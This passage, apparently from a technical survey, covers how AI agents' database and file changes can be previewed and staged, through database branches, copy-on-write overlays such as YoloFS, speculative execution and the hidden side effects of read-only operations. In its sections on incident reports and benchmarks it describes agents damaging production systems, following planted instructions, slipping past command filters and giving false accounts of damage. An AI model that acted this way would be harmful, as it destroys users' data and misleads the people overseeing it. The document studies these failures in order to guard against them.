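PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database this way without an extra product, but *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes some restrictions. The file system must support copy-on-write, the clone must stay on the same database server, and the original can't have any open connections while PostgreSQL makes the clone. The last restriction rules this out for most production databases, though a team could clone from a copy that nobody else is using.

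Branching products also differ in how well they show what changed. Dolt stores tables as a tree and identifies each piece by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Pieces with the same hash are identical, so Dolt can skip them and quickly list the rows that differ between two branches. In the comparison by Ang and colleagues, Neon had no feature for listing differences between branches, and Xata had only a partial one. Without this feature, an agent has to write its own queries to find changes, and will miss any in tables it doesn't check.

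Once somebody approves the result, either the agent can run the original statement again in production, or the database can merge the branch into production by copying over the changed rows. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database that runs in a web browser, offers merging and can also move a branch onto the latest version of the main data.

Rerunning the update and merging the branch can give different results. Suppose that after the agent made its branch, the shop cut the kettle's price from $95 to $90 and added a $30 toaster. Rerunning the update would set the kettle to $99 and the toaster to $33. In a merge, someone would have to choose between $90 and $104.50 for the kettle, because both sides had changed its price. The toaster would stay at $30, because it hadn't been added when the agent ran the trial. Rerunning the update follows the shop's request more closely, but the result can differ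 more from what the approver saw.

Branches also let agents compare several options. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a new crew for a delayed flight. An agent would try various crews, each requiring dozens of updates to several databases, and present the possibilities to a person. In an example from *BranchBench*, an agent adds loyalty tiers to a customer table. Its first thresholds put nearly everyone in the lowest tier, so it returns to the branch that has only the new column and tries others.

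*BranchBench* tests how well current products support this kind of work. It has five workloads, including software development, data cleaning and a tree search that keeps many unfinished plans and extends the most promising ones. No system completed all five within two hours. DAPLab's *branchable databases arent ready for agentic workloads* (2026) reports that in a tree search of 1,000 steps, Neon completed 33 before reaching its limit of 20 active branches, and Dolt completed 170 before time ran out.

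Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Neon starts a new server process for each branch, and the researchers also had to reach it over a network, while they ran Dolt on their own machine. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. These delays matter for an agent that compares hundreds of plans, but much less for someone previewing one migration, which needs only one branch.

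A database branch isolates changes to the database, but not an action's other effects. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single web request that starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database. A branch may also contain customers' real email addresses, so a trigger that sends mail directly could email those customers from the branch.

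### Reading the migration

A schema migration changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column. In many web frameworks, a developer or agent can edit a description of the data in the program's code, and a tool then writes the migration statements that make the database match. Most of these tools can show the statements without running them. Django, a Python framework, does this with the command `sqlmigrate`.

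Reading the statements can reveal mistakes that are invisible in the edited code. Suppose an agent renames the field `phone` to `phone_number`. A migration tool that sees one field disappear and another appear may generate this:

```
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone_number text;
```

The statements delete every phone number. The correct migration is `ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO phone_number`. Both versions leave a table with the same column names, so neither comparing the finished schemas nor testing on an empty database would reveal the loss. The Terraform plan that replaced the customer database also produced the right structure without the data.

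A program can catch some of these mistakes by searching the text for risky statements, such as a dropped column or an index built without `CONCURRENTLY`. This takes almost no time and can't disturb production. But the text doesn't show how many rows a statement will touch or what else will be using the table at the time. Some migrations also include ordinary program code, for example to reformat old addresses. Django's `sqlmigrate` can't translate that code into SQL, so it prints a comment instead.

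### Why a change that passes on a clone can stop production

A clone usually has no other users, so it can't show how a migration will interact with them. The most common trouble is the lock queue. Here is an invented example in which the migration needs only 20 milliseconds of work:

| Time | What happens in production |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | An analyst starts a report that reads the orders table for nine minutes |
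| 10:02 | The migration requests an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock and waits for the report |
| 10:02 onwards | Every new query on the orders table waits behind the migration |
| 10:09 | The report ends, the migration runs for 20 milliseconds, and the queue starts to clear |

The shop can't take or display orders for seven minutes. New reads could have run alongside the report, but PostgreSQL makes them wait behind the migration's lock request. On an idle clone, the same migration gets its lock immediately and finishes in 20 milliseconds. Engineers guard against such outages by setting `lock_timeout`, which cancels the migration if it can't get the lock within, say, two seconds, and then trying again later.

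The size of the table also matters because adding a rule such as "price must be positive" makes PostgreSQL check every existing row while holding the ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) contrasts a laboratory copy of 128 rows with a production table of 5.1 TiB. At one gigabyte a second, reading the production table would take about an hour and a half. With `NOT VALID`, PostgreSQL can add the rule without checking existing rows and check them later under a weaker lock. Adding the rule still needs an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock for a moment and can start a queue.

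PostgresAI used `DROP TABLE` to illustrate the difference between the 128-row copy and the 5.1 TiB production table. On the copy, the command finishes in milliseconds. PostgreSQL normally splits tables into files of one gibibyte, so dropping the production table means deleting more than 5,000 files. Many production systems also have a standby, a second server that repeats every change so it can take over if the first one fails. The standby has to delete the same files, which PostgresAI says can delay later changes. A full-size branch would have the right amount of data but often no standby, so it could miss this problem too.

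Many companies send some queries to a standby to reduce the load on the primary, the server that accepts writes. PostgreSQL counts index use separately on each server, so an index that looks safe to delete because its count on the primary is zero may still be used for thousands of queries an hour on the standby. Deleting it on the primary also deletes it on the standby.

Even idle connections can affect how fast a database function runs. PostgresAI describes a function that creates a temporary table each time it runs. It works well when no other sessions are open but slows down with thousands of idle connections, because each new table changes the database's internal catalogue and PostgreSQL has to send notices of those changes to every session. A clone with one connection won't reproduce this slowdown, however closely its data match production.

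### How safely agents change live databases

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on running PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. The benchmark has 106 scenarios, each with a problem to fix, and restores the database from a snapshot before every run. Six language models and two specialized database agents completed 848 runs in total. These systems identified the problem in 32.7% of runs and fixed it in 19.6%, but achieved a "Safe Pass" in only 12.4%. The highest Safe Pass rate among them was 17.9%, compared with 93.4% for a human database administrator.

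The gap between 19.6% and 12.4% suggests that more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety requirement. A preview that only checked whether the original problem was gone would have approved those repairs. The specialized agents used GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. However, *DiagDBench* (November 2026), a benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases, also found persistent limits in several database agents.

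PostgresAI's benchmark, PGAIBench, tests more directly whether rehearsal helps. It gives models tasks on live clusters of two PostgreSQL servers, a primary and a standby, while other queries run. Acting alone, the models caused 13 measured harms. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score but failed one task in all five attempts by violating an unstated rule against restarting the database. Three of those attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped during rehearsal because the results crossed a threshold the model had set.

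PostgresAI proposes dividing the work among three components. A model called the Analyst investigates, drafts a change and rehearses it on a cloned cluster. A second model, the Auditor, reads the proposal and measurements from the clone, then approves the proposal, rejects it or sends it back. The Actor is an ordinary program and the only component that can write to production. It runs every step on a clone and applies only the steps that the Auditor has approved. The clone has its own standby, so a rehearsal can reveal some problems that wouldn't appear on a single server.

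If a query fails during the rehearsal, a lock blocks other queries, or replication to the standby hangs, the program halts the change before any model reviews it. Checks of the primary alone still missed some errors. For example, Grok 4.7 deleted indexes that seemed unused on the primary, which badly slowed queries on the standby.

PostgresAI then used this process to replay the changes that the models had made to primaries. The automatic checks and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. The approvals matter because a reviewer could block all 13 harmful changes by rejecting everything.

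These results probably overstate how well the design works. The replay was retrospective, so no model had a chance to respond to a rejection by trying something else. PostgresAI also evaluated the process on the same cases it had used to develop it. There were only 13 harms, so even if they were a random sample, blocking 12 of them would be compatible with a true blocking rate as low as 64%. The 378 other changes include some that nobody had classified as safe or harmful, so approving them wasn't necessarily correct. PostgresAI has an interest in the result because it sells a service that runs database changes on a copy and shows the evidence before approval.

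The reviewing models' mistakes may be more informative than the totals. Most models raised fewer false alarms when they had real evidence from a clone. But GLM-5.3 approved a change that makes a column mandatory after it finished quickly on the clone's small table. In production, PostgreSQL might have had to block all access to a far larger table while checking it. The measurement was accurate for the clone, but showing the production table's size beside it would have made it harder to misread. Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite mistake, treating ordinary fluctuations in the clone's measurements as signs of danger and blocking almost every change.

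## Running shell commands on a copy-on-write view of the files

Unlike databases, ordinary files have no `ROLLBACK`. If an agent's shell command overwrites a file, the old contents are gone unless somebody has a backup. Several tools prevent this loss by running the command on an overlay, a copy-on-write view of the files. The command can read and write the overlay as if it were the real files, but the overlay stores the changes separately.

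### Why a command's text is not enough

The command `mv DSC_0004.jpg 2022` moves the photo into the folder 2022 if that folder exists. Otherwise, it renames the photo to 2022 and replaces any file that already has that name. In *ShellVis*, Horowitz and Heer (2026) describe a script that should sort photos into folders by year but never creates the folders. Each photo from 2022 overwrites the one before it, so only the last remains.

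Many agent harnesses screen commands by their text. Zhong and colleagues found that three of the six they examined had more than a hundred built-in rules each. But a rule against `rm` doesn't stop `find -delete` or a line of Python that calls `os.remove`, and a permitted program can sometimes write files or run other code when given unusual arguments. The shell also rewrites commands before running them. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder, because the shell treats an unquoted `~` as the path to that folder.

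Reading the command carefully is also hard. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex added error handling and checks to even a simple file edit, and its longest command was 330 characters long.

### How an overlay works

An overlay combines two layers. The lower layer is the real file system, which the command can only read, and the upper layer starts empty. When the command opens a file, the overlay looks in the upper layer first and uses the real file if it finds nothing there. When the command first writes to a file, the overlay copies the file to the upper layer and changes the copy. When the command deletes a file, the overlay adds a marker that hides the real one. The two layers appear to the command as a single set of files that includes its changes, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

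The upper layer is the preview. In Horowitz and Heer's example there are eight photos, so the layer would contain eight deletion markers and one new file for each year, showing clearly that the command had not put the eight photos in folders. Deleting the upper layer discards the trial, and committing it applies its contents to the real files. As with CAPER, the command runs only once, so the committed files match the preview even if the command used random numbers or the time of day.

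Horowitz and Heer describe a Linux program, `try`, that runs a command on an overlay, a copy-on-write view of the files. The user types `try` in front of the command. The program runs it, then lists the files that changed and offers to commit the changes. It also makes the overlay the command's root folder, so a full path such as `/etc/hosts` leads to the overlay's version of the file.

ShellVis applies the idea to writing scripts. Each time the user saves a script, ShellVis runs it from the same starting state and shows, beside each line, what the line printed and which files it changed. To separate each line's file changes from the others', it stacks one overlay on another. Each command writes to the top layer. ShellVis then lists the changes there, moves them down a layer, and clears the top for the next command. The photo script takes about 3.5 seconds in ShellVis and 0.5 seconds on its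 own.

Seven people with at least a year of shell experience tried ShellVis, and all gave its sandboxing the highest rating for helpfulness. The group was small and recruited through social media, and the tasks suited the tool. Several participants said it made them more confident, which could be dangerous with the current prototype. The prototype runs on macOS, which lacks some of the Linux features that `try` relies on. A script that uses a full path can therefore still change the real file, and Horowitz and Heer don't consider the prototype safe for users who may not know this.

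ShellVis isolates only a script's changes to files. If a script calls a paid web service, ShellVis will call it again every time the user saves. Only one of the seven participants mentioned effects other than file changes. Horowitz and Heer suggest pausing the script before such an effect and letting the user approve it or type in the expected reply, but they haven't tested this.

### What 290 reports of misuse show

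Zhong and colleagues designed an overlay for agents, called YoloFS, after studying the 290 reports of misuse mentioned earlier. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. In 158 of them harm had occurred, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Many reports had more than one cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
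| The model didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| The model followed instructions an attacker had planted | 21 |
| The harness's rules, filters or sandbox failed | 147 |
| The harness's fixed access policy didn't suit the task | 130 |
| The user had switched off approval prompts | 80 |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 |

In half of the 56 cases of unfollowed instructions, the harness had removed the instruction from the model's context while shortening a long session. A more obedient model wouldn't have helped in those cases, because it wouldn't have had the instruction either.

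The researchers examined the consequences in the 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. Of the reports where they could tell which files were involved, 42% concerned files outside the project, such as system settings, personal documents and passwords. A preview limited to the project folder would miss these files, and so would Git. Git also skips any project files the user has told it to ignore, and the agent can delete Git's history.

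In cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time, acknowledged the damage 21% of the time, and gave a false account 11% of the time. This is a strong reason to get the list of changes from the file system rather than from the agent. The percentages cover only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, so they don't show how often agents cause damage.

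### Staging, snapshots and permissions in YoloFS

YoloFS sits on top of the computer's whole file system, and every shell command the agent issues runs inside it. It stages the changes, holding them until the user commits or discards them, and the agent cannot commit or discard them itself.

Renaming or moving a large file in Linux's standard overlay copies it to the upper layer, even though its contents stay the same. YoloFS avoids this by storing contents separately from names. It keeps new and changed contents in a store of numbered items. An override tree records what each changed path now leads to, which can be a numbered item, a real file or folder at another path, or nothing. A journal records each change to the tree.

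Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with six system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system. The real folder `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| Call | What YoloFS does | What the agent now sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | Creates empty item 1 and points `a/x` to it | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2. Write to `a/x` | Writes to item 1, with no new journal entry | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
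| 3. Delete `a/y` | Points `a/y` to nothing | `a/x`, `a/z` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Points `a/y` to item 1 and `a/x` to nothing | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
| 5. Create folder `c` | Creates item 2, an empty folder | `a/y`, `a/z`, `c` |
| 6. Move folder `a` to `c/b` | Points `c/b` to the real folder `a`, and `a` to nothing | `c/b/y`, `c/b/z` |

The real folder still contains all three original files. For the review, YoloFS replays the journal and reports the net result: `a` has moved to `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. The new text in `y` was first written to `x`, but the user doesn't need that to judge the outcome. YoloFS never had to copy `z`.

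YoloFS shows the user the net result of the session. After each command, it also takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

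Restoring a snapshot can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS stops some accesses before they happen. Users can set rules for files and folders that allow access, deny it, permit only reading, or require the user's approval first. When a command tries to access a path that requires approval, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the program. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

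Suppose an agent runs `cargo build` on a project that includes a malicious package. The command looks routine, but during the build the package tries to read the user's SSH key, which can give access to other computers. YoloFS prompts the user for permission, and the user refuses. Afterwards, the agent sees the refusal and any files the package changed, and can undo the changes and choose another package.

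### Which damage the agent recognized

Zhong and colleagues tested whether seeing the effects helps an agent correct itself. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did damage. They didn't tell it to look for any. On its own, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program before running it and asked the user what to do. With YoloFS, it undid the damage in 8 tasks and accepted it in 3. These are six of the 11:

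| Command | Hidden effect | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Check code for mistakes | Deletes source files | Undid it as unusual for such a tool |
| Reformat code | Deletes documentation and rewrites source files | Undid it as destructive |
| Build a package | Deletes the source folder, README and licence | Undid it |
| Deploy | Copies the source folder elsewhere and deletes the original | Accepted it as normal deployment |
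| Install | Replaces settings with production defaults | Accepted it as expected |
| Fix configuration | Resets settings files | Accepted it as expected fixes |

The agent had an accurate list of changes each time, and seems to have judged them by whether they suited the command's stated purpose. Checking code does not require deleting it, whereas deployment does involve moving code and installation does involve writing settings. The list did not show that the user still needed the source folder in its original place, or the old settings. Being able to read the command made little difference, since the agent accepted the effects of the deployment script, which was short and readable, but undid those of the code checker, which was a compiled program.

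YoloFS kept the three accepted changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them. Zhong and colleagues count this as preventing harm, but no user took part in the test, and someone who saw that an installer had modified `config.json` might well have accepted the change too. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test, a session on the Linux kernel produced more than 100,000 files to commit. Nobody would read a list that long, so a preview would need to group the files, for example by separating build output from source changes.

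The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced its average interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex completed all of them, also averaging 0.4 interruptions, by trying each command in a sandbox and asking only when a command needed to run outside it. The interruption counts exclude the final review in YoloFS. The test program automatically allowed every request, so the results don't show how well people would answer.

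### Trying out whole sessions

YoloFS adds its own file system to the Linux kernel, which a user without administrator rights can't do. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that works from an ordinary account. It intercepts system calls that involve files and redirects writes to an upper folder. When the command finishes, Sandlock can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. It adds about five milliseconds to a command's start-up time, plus a delay whenever its supervising program has to handle a file operation.

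Sandlock can instead use BranchFS, a file system from the same developers, which avoids those delays by capturing writes itself. BranchFS lets an agent create branches of its workspace and commit or abandon them. However, in Zhong and colleagues' speed tests, BranchFS was more than 20 times slower than the other file systems at operations such as renaming and deleting, and a bug stopped it from getting past the first build in the kernel test.

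File overlays don't help with a program that is already running. If an agent works in an open spreadsheet, the unsaved changes are in memory, not on disk. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) clones the whole desktop, including windows, clipboard, running programs and files. The user can keep working in the original while the agent tries something in the clone. The two share memory until one of them changes it. TClone took about 10 seconds to create 16 clones, compared with more than 50 seconds for CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving and restoring running programs.

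TClone closes outside network connections in the clone, because a remote server can't treat two copies of a program as the same client. The clone has to open any new connections itself.

TClone needs a modified Linux kernel, but *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs programs on a substitute kernel that is itself an ordinary program, so it doesn't require special privileges. It was tested on chip-design software that takes a long time to load. Copying a running session took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds to save the session to disk and load it again. For a larger design, six copies used 40.9 GB of memory instead of 62.4 GB, even after each had made its own changes. The tests replayed fixed commands without a language model, so they don't show whether agents make better decisions when they can copy sessions.

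| System | What a trial gets its own copy of | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `try` | Files | Linux |
| Sandlock | Files | Linux 6.12 or later |
| YoloFS | Files, with a snapshot after each command | An additional file system in the Linux kernel |
| TClone | Files, memory, running programs and the desktop | A modified Linux kernel |
| TimeTravelContainer | Files, memory and running programs | An ordinary account on Linux, macOS or Windows |

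Copying more of the system makes the trial more realistic but the result harder to present. An approver can read a list of changed files but couldn't interpret a list of changed memory pages, so they would have to look at the cloned screen or compare saved documents. Committing the changes is also harder, because TClone can merge files that both the user and the agent have edited, but it can't merge memory. It replaces a program's memory with the clone's, which would discard anything the user had typed into that program after the clone was made.

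### Running actions before the agent asks for them

Overlays can also save time, because agents spend long periods waiting for builds and tests. A smaller model can often guess what the agent will do next. In *speculative execution*, the system runs the guessed action on a copy of the files while the agent is still busy. If the agent then requests that action, the result may be ready.

The result is only usable if running the action now would produce the same thing. An approver with an old preview has the same problem. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, require four conditions before they accept a result:

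- The agent has requested exactly the action that ran.
- Every file the action read is unchanged, and every file it looked for without finding is still missing.
- The recorded output is intact, leaving out details that vary from run to run.
- The action's changes can still be applied to the current files.

In the notation used earlier, the first condition rules out a change from a to a', and the second rules out any change from s0 to s1 in the files the action depended on. In one run, TomasuLLM checked the syntax of a file before the agent asked for the check. The agent then edited the file, so TomasuLLM discarded the result and ran the check again.

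Shell commands don't declare which files they will read, so TomasuLLM traces their system calls. It doesn't run some actions early, including sending messages over the network and restarting shared services.

*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check, accepting a test run's result only if the action is the same and the file system is still at the version the run started from. This takes a single comparison, but it rejects more results. If somebody edits a README file, AOSpec will discard a test run that never read it, while TomasuLLM could keep it. The comparison covers only files, so a system built this way also has to recognize actions that depend on a clock or a remote server, which can change without affecting the file system's version.

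On 100 software tasks, an agent with TomasuLLM worked 1.31 times as fast as the same agent without it. Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 validation records from longer tasks and found no wrongly accepted results, which puts the error rate on similar work below 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after the trial, and TomasuLLM caught or avoided all of them. AOSpec reduced running time by 11.8% to 32.5%, with larger reductions for faster models. That result comes from replaying recorded sessions, so AOSpec did not commit anything in a live session.

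Only 42% of TomasuLLM's guesses led to an accepted result, but the rest did no harm because they ran on copies. The same checks could make delayed approvals safer. When someone approves a staged change, software could check whether the files it depends on have changed since the trial, and repeat the trial only if they have.

### What the file layer misses

Discarding the upper layer doesn't undo a command's network requests, and even a request that only seems to read can change a remote system. Sandlock can limit which servers a command contacts, and Wang and Zheng propose holding outgoing web requests until the user commits. Holding requests could work for a notification, but a program that needs a reply before continuing would get stuck. TClone can restrict a clone's network access, delay outside actions or require approval for them, but it doesn't reverse emails or payments.

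A command can have effects even when the list of changed files is empty. Programs outside the overlay still use the real disk, so if a command deletes a table through a database server that is already running, the server changes its files on the real disk and the upper layer stays empty. Previewing that deletion would require a database branch. Commands can also stop other programs, replace the contents of the clipboard or print a document.

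Hardware devices cause a similar problem. Linux represents a USB drive as a special file, but that file has no stored contents for an overlay to copy, so anything written directly to it goes to the drive.

Reading a secret doesn't change a file, so it leaves nothing in the upper layer. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' study. YoloFS can ask the user before a command opens a password file, but if they agree, the command can send the password elsewhere, and anything it prints goes back to the model.

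Some files appear in the preview but have their main effect later. A Git hook, for instance, appears in a list of changes as one small text file, but it is a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) adds special checks for hooks, build scripts and other files that could run code after the user accepts them.

The user may also edit files while the agent is working. An overlay shows the agent its own version of each file it has changed and the user's latest version of every other file, so its tests may pass or fail on a mixture of old and new files. At commit, the agent's version of a file could overwrite the user's recent edits. The commit procedure that Zhong and colleagues describe puts each staged file in place without merging it with newer edits.

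Aegis OS deals with this by comparing three versions of each file: the original, the user's current one and the agent's. If only the agent has changed the file, Aegis OS uses the agent's version. If both have changed it, Aegis OS combines edits to different lines and reports a conflict when they overlap. Edits to different lines can still clash, as when the user renames a function and the agent adds a call to the old name. Aegis OS can run a test command on the merged files before committing them, and it caught all ten such conflicts in Zhao's evaluation.

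### 48,000 files deleted through linked folders

In September 2026, a deletion that passed through linked folders removed 48,000 files. A linked folder is an entry that leads to a folder somewhere else. Suppose `cache` in a project is a link to a company's photo archive. Both `rm -r cache` and `rm -r cache/*` look as if they affect only the project. The first removes only the link, but the second deletes the photos, because the shell follows the link to list its contents.

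An overlay covering both the links and the folders they led to would have kept the real files and recorded the deletions at their true location. The approver could have seen that the command would delete files outside the folder it named. The number of files might have been less obvious, because one deletion marker can stand for a whole folder, and a preview listing only markers could have reduced thousands of files to a few lines. The preview should therefore also count the files under each marker.

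An overlay or copy of the project alone wouldn't have been enough, because it would have contained the same link to the real archive. Aegis OS works on a copy of the project but also blocks writes outside it, so it should stop such a deletion but could not preview it.

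## Side effects of operations that are supposed only to read

Most previews rely on the assumption that reading a system doesn't change it. Terraform reads live servers to make a plan, an agent counts rows before deleting them, and Claude Code's plan mode lets the model run commands to explore. In all six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, the built-in tools could by default read project files without the user's approval.

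Most reads are harmless, but some use up a single-use link, send data to a third party or delete something. An approver can't prevent these effects by rejecting the plan, because they happen while the agent is still preparing it. In the notation used earlier, such a read also moves the system away from s0, so the preview itself causes state drift.

### Safe requests on the web

The designers of the web had to decide what counts as reading long before agents existed. Every request in HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with servers, names a method, such as GET to ask for a page or POST to submit data like an order. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe, as is HEAD, which fetches information about a page without its content.

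This definition covers what the client asks for, so a safe request can still change something. Most servers add a line to a log after every request, and a full log can make a server fail. Clicking an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Fielding counts both requests as safe because the client didn't ask for these effects and can't be held accountable for them. The user of an agent may care less about who is accountable than about whether the effect happens.

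The standard also requires site owners to make sure that a GET request can't trigger an action selected by an address such as `page?do=delete`. Otherwise, any program that follows links automatically, such as a search engine's crawler, may delete things.

Some searches are too long or too sensitive to put in a web address, so many sites send them by POST. A program that checks only the method can't distinguish such a search from a purchase. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new safe method that carries the search in the body of the request. The server may still create something when it handles a QUERY request, such as a temporary page that holds the results.

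### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which made browsing faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Backpack, an online organizer made by the software company 37signals, used ordinary links for actions such as "delete this", and its users soon reported that their pages were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on 37signals' blog, Signal v. Noise, traced the losses to the accelerator, which had requested the delete links. Backpack asked users to confirm deletions, but it did so with JavaScript that ran when somebody clicked, so the accelerator bypassed the confirmation.

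Passwords gave no protection, because the accelerator ran on the user's computer and had access to the same pages as the user. One reader of the post couldn't use webmail because the accelerator followed the sign-out link after every login. Another lost sales leads from a company database. eWeek reported complaints about deleted accounts on Backpack and Basecamp, another 37signals product. 37signals began blocking the accelerator.

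Readers who tested the program disagreed about which links it fetched. One saw it fetch only links that the page had marked for fetching in advance, while another saw it fetch a link after the pointer had rested there for half a second. They also disagreed about who was at fault. Under the HTTP standard of the time, GET "should not" do anything except retrieve (the current standard uses "must"). Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, countered that a second standard defines "should not" to allow exceptions. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that many developers had thought a login page justified an exception, since automatic programs had never got past one before.

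An agent that browses with its user's login is in much the same position as the accelerator. Unlike the accelerator, it can read the words "delete this", but it can't tell from a link labelled "Unsubscribe" whether following it will end the subscription immediately or open a page that asks for confirmation.

### What reading can do

Reading can give information away. Suppose an agent compares delivery prices by opening a web address that contains a customer's postcode and order value. The courier's server receives both, and Reschke and colleagues point out that an address is more likely to end up in a log than the body of a request. Opening an email can load an image from the sender's server, so the sender learns that somebody has read it.

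An attacker can exploit this by planting text that gets an agent to put private data in a web address, so a tool that only fetches pages may be enough to leak a password. YoloFS's prompts before an agent reads secrets don't help if the password is already in the agent's conversation. Such leaks are also easy to miss. Of Zhong and colleagues' reports that covered whether the affected user noticed the harm, 8% involved harm the user never noticed, typically stolen credentials.

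Some things can be read only once. If an agent opens a password-reset link to check that it works, the link may no longer work for the user. Message queues hand out jobs, such as orders to be packed, and many hide a message for a while after one program receives it so that another doesn't do the same job. An agent that looks at the next ten orders can therefore delay them. Some queues also set a message aside as faulty if programs repeatedly receive it without finishing the job, which an agent could trigger by continuing to look.

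A read can also block other people's work. One reader of the Signal v. Noise post had built systems that locked a record when somebody opened it for editing, so a program that fetched every link would have locked every record. Terraform normally locks its state file while it makes a plan, so a colleague who tries to apply a change during that time gets an error. An agent's reads can use up a company's hourly allowance of requests to a payment service, leaving none for the company's checkout page. An agent that tests whether an old password still works may lock the account after a few failed attempts.

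Some databases charge for the amount of data a query scans. At $6 a terabyte, a query that scans a 20-terabyte table costs $120, and an agent that runs fifty versions of that query will spend $6,000 without changing a row. Limiting the result to ten rows may not reduce the price, because the database may still scan the whole table.

Some reads run code. To list the tests in a Python project, a testing tool usually has to import the test files, and Python executes a file's top-level code when it imports it. If that code empties a database table, listing the tests will empty the table.

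A preview that lists changed files or rows would show few of these effects. Running the read on a copy helps when the effect stays inside the copy, as emptying the table would if the copy included the test database. But it can't make a used link work again or refund the charge for a query.

### Preview commands that act

Some commands that people use to preview an action can carry out part or all of it. These four PostgreSQL statements look like ways of inspecting data:

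```
EXPLAIN DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';

EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';

SELECT nextval('invoice_number');

WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled' RETURNING *
)
SELECT * FROM gone;
```

Only the first statement leaves the database unchanged. `EXPLAIN` shows how PostgreSQL would find the rows and estimates how many there are. The second statement deletes the orders and prints a table of timings, because `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement in order to time it. The third takes the next number from a sequence, and as described earlier, a rollback won't return it. The last deletes orders and lists the ones it deleted, so its output looks like that of any other query.

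`SELECT` can also call functions that someone at the company wrote. For example, `SELECT monthly_summary()` might only add up sales, or it might also move old orders to an archive. The agent would have to read the function's code to find out.

Terraform's external data source runs a program chosen by the user and passes its output to the configuration. The program normally runs during planning and is supposed to have no side effects, but Terraform doesn't check this. Suppose the program requests a free network address from a company's address register, which reserves each address it gives out. An agent that runs twenty plans while correcting its configuration will reserve twenty addresses.

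`make -n` can also run commands before it reaches the lines, mentioned earlier, that it runs despite the option. If a makefile sets a version number with `$(shell ./next-version)`, make runs that script while reading the file, and if the script increments a stored counter, every dry run increments it. Make also updates included makefiles before it prints anything, which can mean running the commands that generate them.

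In Kubernetes, the developer of an admission webhook has to declare whether it has side effects. The current version accepts either `None` or `NoneOnDryRun`, which is for a webhook that skips its side effects during a dry run. Kubernetes flags dry-run requests when it sends them to the webhook, but can't verify that the webhook behaves as declared. If a webhook declared as `None` adds a row to an outside database, it will also add one during every server-side dry run.

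### How agent systems decide what counts as a read

The simplest method is a list of commands that the agent may run without approval. Such lists have the weaknesses of text filters described earlier, which contributed to 52 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports.

Tools outside the shell usually have descriptive names, so software can look for words such as "get" and "delete". In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched source code for destructive tools partly by looking for verbs in their names, but ignored the verbs if the name started with a word such as "get" or "list". This rule would have passed over a tool called `get_and_delete` that returns a record and then removes it, although the search could still have found the tool through its description or other signs. A closer check of 40 repositories showed that the search had missed 83% of the destructive tools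 in them. It hadn't recognized about half of the missed tools as tools at all, and had found the rest without flagging them as suspicious.

Foreguard, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks every word in a tool's name, since a name can combine a read and a write, as in its documentation's example `get_and_delete`. It treats a tool as a write unless it is clearly a read. It also checks the arguments, since a tool called `fetch` can send a DELETE request. Foreguard runs the calls it considers reads and tells the agent that the others succeeded without running them. A write mistaken for a read therefore takes effect during the preview, while a read mistaken for a write leaves the agent without data it needs. Rules based on names can't catch every write, because a tool called `get_message` might remove the message it returns.

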